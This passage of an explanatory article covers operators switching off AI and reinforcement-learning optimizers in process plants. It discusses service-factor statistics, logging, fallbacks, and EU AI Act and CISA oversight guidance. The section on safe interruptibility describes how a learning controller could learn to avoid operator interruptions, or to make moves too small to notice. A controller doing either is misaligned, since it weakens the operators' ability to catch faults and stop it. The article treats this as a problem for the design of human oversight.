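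The model can also be wrong from the first day. Boder warns that flow meter errors can cause software for fitting models to test data to produce gains that break the mass balance, so that more material appears to enter a vessel than leaves it. A neural network trained on data from the same meters could learn the same error. An operator who sees a level rise when it should be steady has evidence against the model, with or without an explanation of its moves.

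An operator's switch-off is often the only safeguard against a controller that performs badly without reaching the limits that trigger a trip or an automatic fallback.

The right to stop a controller can matter even if nobody uses it. At Yokkaichi, operators could return to conventional control at any time, and the alarms and interlocks stayed active. Sakura told Yokogawa's conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", according to Control Global. The plant might never have closed the loop without those arrangements. An owner who valued the off switch only by how often operators used it could miss this benefit.

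An operator who switches off a sound controller out of ignorance may still be acting responsibly. Boder calls it "quite reasonable" for operators to switch off a controller when they do not know how it works. They are accountable for the unit and cannot supervise software if they do not know what it should be doing. The mistake in that case was to put the controller into service without training the operators.

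### The case for an adoption failure

A needless switch-off causes no alarm and no off-spec product, so nobody has to explain the loss. Imubit values its controller on one hydrocracker at $8–12 million a year. With three shifts a day, that is about $7,000–11,000 a shift. If operators needlessly switched it off for one shift in ten, the refinery would lose roughly $0.8–1.2 million a year.

Even a justified switch-off becomes an adoption failure when no repair follows. Switching off a faulty controller protects the unit, but it leaves the fault in place and removes the symptoms that might have led an engineer to find it. If the operator tells nobody, the next shift turns the controller on, meets the same fault and turns it off again, or leaves it off. The optimizer on Boder's catalytic cracker had been off for quite a while before anyone called him in.

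Boder finds that operators also sometimes cause a controller's poor performance themselves, by making changes without realizing their effect. For example, if one shift clamps reflux, the controller has only steam to regulate two impurities. A later shift may see it performing poorly and switch it off. The service factor records only the switch-off, which looks like evidence against the controller.

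### Two plants with the same service factor

Switch-offs can be safety checks or adoption failures, and a service factor cannot show which account fits a given plant. Two hypothetical plants illustrate this, where a shift is "faulty" if the unit would have run better without the controller, whatever the cause. At Plant A, 2% of shifts are faulty, and operators switch the controller off in 80% of faulty shifts and 10% of sound ones. At Plant B, 12% of shifts are faulty, and operators switch it off in 80% of faulty shifts and 2% of sound ones. Operators at both plants therefore switch the controller off in about 11% of all shifts.

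The share of shifts with the controller off is

- Plant A: 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.114
- Plant B: 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 0.1136

| Per 1,000 shifts | Plant A | Plant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty, switched off | 16 | 96 |
| Faulty, left on | 4 | 24 |
| Sound, switched off | 98 | 18 |
| Sound, left on | 882 | 862 |
| Service factor | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Share of switch-offs that were justified | 14% | 85% |

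Plant A has a good controller that its operators often reject for no good reason, so it needs training, better displays or a controller that behaves more as they expect. Plant B has a bad controller and operators who judge it well, so it needs engineers to repair the controller. If both managers pressed their operators to halve all switch-offs, Plant A would keep a sound controller on in 49 more shifts and a faulty one on in 8 more. The corresponding figures for Plant B would be 9 and 48.

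Operators at Plant A may still be right to switch off as often as they do. Suppose that leaving a faulty controller on for a shift costs *c*, and switching off a sound one loses a benefit *b*. In 1,000 shifts, Plant A's switch-offs save 16*c* and lose 98*b*, so they pay for themselves if *c* is more than about six times *b*. With the hydrocracker's figures, leaving a faulty controller on for a shift would have to cost at least $45,000–67,000. One spoiled tank of product might cost that much, but a slightly low yield would not. At Plant B, the switch-offs pay for themselves if *c* is more than about a fifth of *b*.

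The share of justified switch-offs also falls when the controller improves. If engineers cut Plant A's faults from 2% of shifts to 0.5% and the operators behaved as before, only 4% of switch-offs would be justified. An owner who judged operators by that figure would conclude they had become worse. CISA asks owners to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true ones, and the same caution applies when judging people who watch for rare faults.

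### What a plant would have to log

The service factor is a single number that depends on how often the controller is faulty, how often operators catch a fault, and how often they reject sound control. Reviewing every switch-off would show which ones were justified and so distinguish Plant A from Plant B.

Reviewing only the switch-offs would still not show how often operators leave a faulty controller running. A third plant might have a controller that is faulty in 16% of shifts and operators who catch only one fault in ten, but who also switch it off in about 11.7% of sound shifts. In 1,000 shifts, this plant would have 16 justified switch-offs and 98 unjustified ones, the same as Plant A. But its operators would leave a faulty controller running in 144 shifts, compared with 4 at Plant A. To tell the two plants apart, engineers also have to review some shifts in which nobody intervened.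 In 50 such shifts chosen at random, they should find about eight faults at the third plant and probably none at Plant A.

Reviewers then need enough information to decide whether the controller was at fault.

| Record | What it helps to decide |
| --- | --- |
| Who or what took the controller off, and when it came back | Whether an operator switched it off or a fallback acted, and how long it stayed off |
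| Every change to a limit, with the name and time | Whether an earlier clamp caused the trouble |
| Sensor readings and their quality flags | Whether the controller had bad data |
| The moves the controller proposed, including while it was off | Whether it was about to do something harmful |
| The version of the model or policy | Whether the fault began with a retraining |
| The operator's reason, and any request to stop that somebody refused | What the operator knew that the instruments did not |

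Much of this record already exists or should. In Control Engineering, Kern writes that he wants to analyse console logs, which hold operators' changes to setpoints, outputs and modes. CISA recommends recording an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and giving the AI its own identity in the log so that nobody confuses its actions with a person's. The operator's reason is the item most likely to be missing. At Yokkaichi, for example, operators who wanted to stop the AI asked by phone, so the logs may not show why.

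After an operator switches the controller off, only its first few proposed moves show directly what it was about to do. The operator's moves put the unit on a different path, so the controller's proposals an hour later respond to those moves as well as to the original problem. Engineers need a simulator to judge these later proposals, and that simulator may share the controller's errors.

Reviewers should also judge each case from the readings up to the decision, without knowing whether the operator switched off. Otherwise they may treat the switch-off itself as evidence of a fault.

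### When the check works

Switching off a controller can prevent harm only if the operator can see the fault in time, can run the unit by hand, and has a simpler controller ready to take over. Opacity in the controller mainly makes faults harder to see in time, while a long period without trouble can weaken all three conditions.

#### Seeing the fault in time

Suppose a bad move would flood a column in 40 minutes, and an operator needs 15 minutes to bring the column back by hand. The operator then has 25 minutes to notice the problem and decide whether to intervene. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

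With linear MPC, engineers can display the predicted value of each controlled variable beside the measured one. Boder treats a large gap between the two as a sign of a poor model, and the gap can appear well before the column floods. Engineers could run the same check on a learned controller that has a predictive network, but without one, the operator sees only the strange move and its eventual effect. For catching faults, a forecast that can be compared with plant measurements may therefore matter more than an explanation of the move.

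Some faults appear too slowly for any operator to catch. If a policy that rations catalyst over a year has the ageing rate wrong, no single shift will look bad. Engineers have to find this error by comparing months of results with the plan.

When faults are rare, operators also get little practice at spotting them. In a plant with three shifts a day and five crews, each crew works about 219 shifts a year. At Plant A's fault rate, four or five of those would be faulty. At a rate of 0.1%, a crew would see one faulty shift about every four and a half years. At that rate, it would also take years of logs to measure how often operators catch faults. Even if a plant had 20 faulty shifts and operators caught 16, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. Testing operators on artificial faults in a training simulator would measure the catch rate much sooner.

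#### Running the unit by hand

A learned optimizer may move the unit into a region where operators have never run it, such as closer to flooding, and then return control to them there. Operators who do not know why the controller moved the unit there may not know which setting to change first, even though the controller's opacity does not directly make them worse at operating valves.

CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Long trouble-free running is a greater threat to those skills than needless switch-offs, which keep operators in practice. A plant whose optimizer is almost never off would have to provide that practice through planned periods of manual running or simulator sessions.

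#### Having something to fall back on

Taking an optimizer out of closed loop leaves its last moves in place, so the basic loops may keep holding the steam and reflux setpoints that worried the operator. A usable fallback therefore needs safe starting values as well as a working controller.

An MPC controller kept in reserve decays like any other. If neglected linear controllers often stop being useful within two or three years, a reserve that nobody has tested since the RL optimizer arrived may be useless by the time operators need it. Running the reserve for one day a month would show whether it still works, but would give up about 3% of the optimizer's extra benefit. The plant can also depend on the reserve for longer when the optimizer is opaque, as CISA lists longer recovery times among the effects of AI that people cannot explain.

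### Open switch-offs and hidden clamps

Locking most limits, as a few of Boder's sites do, means that operators switch the controller off instead of clamping it, which forces engineers to act. The case for locking is strongest when repair is quick. On King's column, the controller could produce 2.4 extra units of butane, but an operator's limit on reflux lost 1.6 of them. If a switch-off loses all 2.4, a year-long clamp loses as much butane as an eight-month switch-off, and far more than a switch-off that engineers repair within a week.

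But a switch-off forces engineers to act only if the site has engineers who notice it and have time to respond. On a neglected site, the controller stays off and the owner loses all of its benefit instead of two-thirds. Locked limits also stop an operator from protecting one weak pump while the controller runs the rest of the unit. And Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use a model they could adjust, so locking the limits may itself cause switch-offs.

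A plant could get most of the benefit of locking without these drawbacks by making clamps visible and temporary. The operator could tighten a limit freely, but the software would record who did it and why, and the tighter limit would lapse after a few shifts unless somebody renewed it. The software should warn the operator before a limit lapses, because the pump may still be weak. For a well-staffed site with bad habits, locking may still be better. Boder thinks the choice depends on the site and its operators.

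### Controllers that learn from being interrupted

Most of the commercial RL optimizers described so far learn on a simulator before they run the plant. A controller that keeps learning while it runs the plant raises another problem, because each switch-off can change what it learns.

Orseau and Armstrong defined safe interruptibility in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), and *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) summarizes their definition. The learner follows its own policy, but an outside signal can replace its action with another, with probability θ. This probability starts below 1 so that the learner can still try its own actions, and approaches 1 over time so that it eventually responds to every interruption. The learner is safely interruptible if the policy it ends up with would collect the most reward if interruptions never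 happened again.

Whether it meets this standard depends on how it values a move. Suppose a controller can push a column hard or run it gently. Pushing gives a reward of 10 now and leads to a state worth 50 if the controller stays on, but there is a 50% chance that operators take over in that state, and running the column manually is worth only 20. Running gently gives a reward of 5 now and leads to a state worth 45, where operators never take over. The controller discounts future value by a factor of 0.9.

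Q-learning, a standard RL method, values the next state by the best action available there, whether or not the controller gets to take it:

- Push: 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55
- Run gently: 5 + 0.9 × 45 = 45.5

A method that learns from what actually happens next, such as Sarsa, includes the interruptions:

- Push: 10 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 20) = 41.5
- Run gently: 5 + 0.9 × 45 = 45.5

Q-learning still learns to push despite operator interventions, whereas Sarsa learns to avoid the states in which they occur. The 2017 paper describes off-policy methods, which can learn about one policy while following another, as good candidates for safe interruptibility. Q-learning is one such method, and it is safely interruptible if it explores enough.

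That condition may not hold on a plant. If operators always take over when the column nears flooding, there will be no data on what the controller's moves would have achieved there. Some of BCOOLER's most useful training data came from its own time in control, and systematic switch-offs would have removed that data.

It is also unclear whether a plant controller should ignore interruptions when it learns. Learning to avoid switch-offs would teach it something true about the unit at Plant B, where most of them are justified, but mostly the operators' mistaken objections at Plant A. The controller might also learn to make moves too small or slow for operators to notice, which would weaken the check. The owner can use the log to identify which plant it has, and developers could use the same log to decide which interruptions the controller should learn from.

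None of this matters much for a frozen policy, whose internal numbers no longer change. However often operators switch it off, it will make the same choice from the same readings and recent history. The interruptions can affect it only if engineers later retrain it on plant records that include them. CISA recommends regular model updates, so those records should show when a person was in control.

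### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act treats the ability to stop a system as a safeguard. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to over-reliance, and override it or decide not to use it. Overseers must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Article 14 does not require owners to check whether people stop the system at the right times.

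These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and most plant optimizers will probably fall outside that category. One way a system can qualify is through the list of sectors in Annex III of the Act. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, the infrastructure entry covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not name refineries or chemical plants. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, the entry covers even a power station only if the authorities have designated its owner a "critical entity".

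The other route is through regulated products and could cover equipment in any plant. It applies when the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives examples close to process plants, such as AI that triggers a shutdown based on predicted runaway pressure or monitored gas concentrations. Machinery is now treated separately. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that most of the high-risk provisions no longer apply to it directly.

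Both routes usually depend on whether the software is a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimization, automation and similar purposes. But it still includes any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of a farm sprayer whose AI may be there to save chemicals but could injure people if it failed to respond to someone nearby.

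An RL optimizer that trims steam use on a column with independent trips seems to fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines partly because existing safety systems keep working independently. Safety layers like those at Yokkaichi would support the same argument. The case is less clear for an optimizer that directly controls a reactor capable of running away. The page also excludes a traffic optimizer that does not directly trigger changes, but it lists software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, which suggests that closed-loop control is more likely to count as high-risk than advice. None of its examples is a closed-loop process optimizer. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of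 Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

The duties will also not apply for some time. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems on the Annex III list (originally August 2, 2026) and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in regulated products (originally August 2, 2027). McCann FitzGerald adds that Annex III systems in use before the 2027 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. It is unclear whether retraining a policy would count as a significant design change.

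### What CISA and its partners recommend

The voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners covers many more plants, because it addresses owners of critical infrastructure in general and discusses reinforcement learning, among other methods. It advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, to set thresholds at which control returns to non-AI systems, and to make sure AI-enabled processes can revert to traditional automation or manual operation. It also recommends that contracts with suppliers specify when AI features can be disabled and give the operator control over this.

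A person cannot sensibly approve every move of an optimizer that acts every five minutes. Where AI changes control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to decide when a person should step in. An RL optimizer could likewise run freely within its usual range and wait for approval before leaving it. Operators would then review a few unusual moves instead of watching hundreds of ordinary ones.

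The agencies encourage owners to try explanation tools but say it is an open question whether these are adequate for operational technology. They also tell owners to plan how to bypass or replace the AI and to include that plan in their existing safety and incident procedures. For an owner about to replace MPC, this means deciding before commissioning which controller takes over when an operator switches the AI off, and who will maintain that controller.
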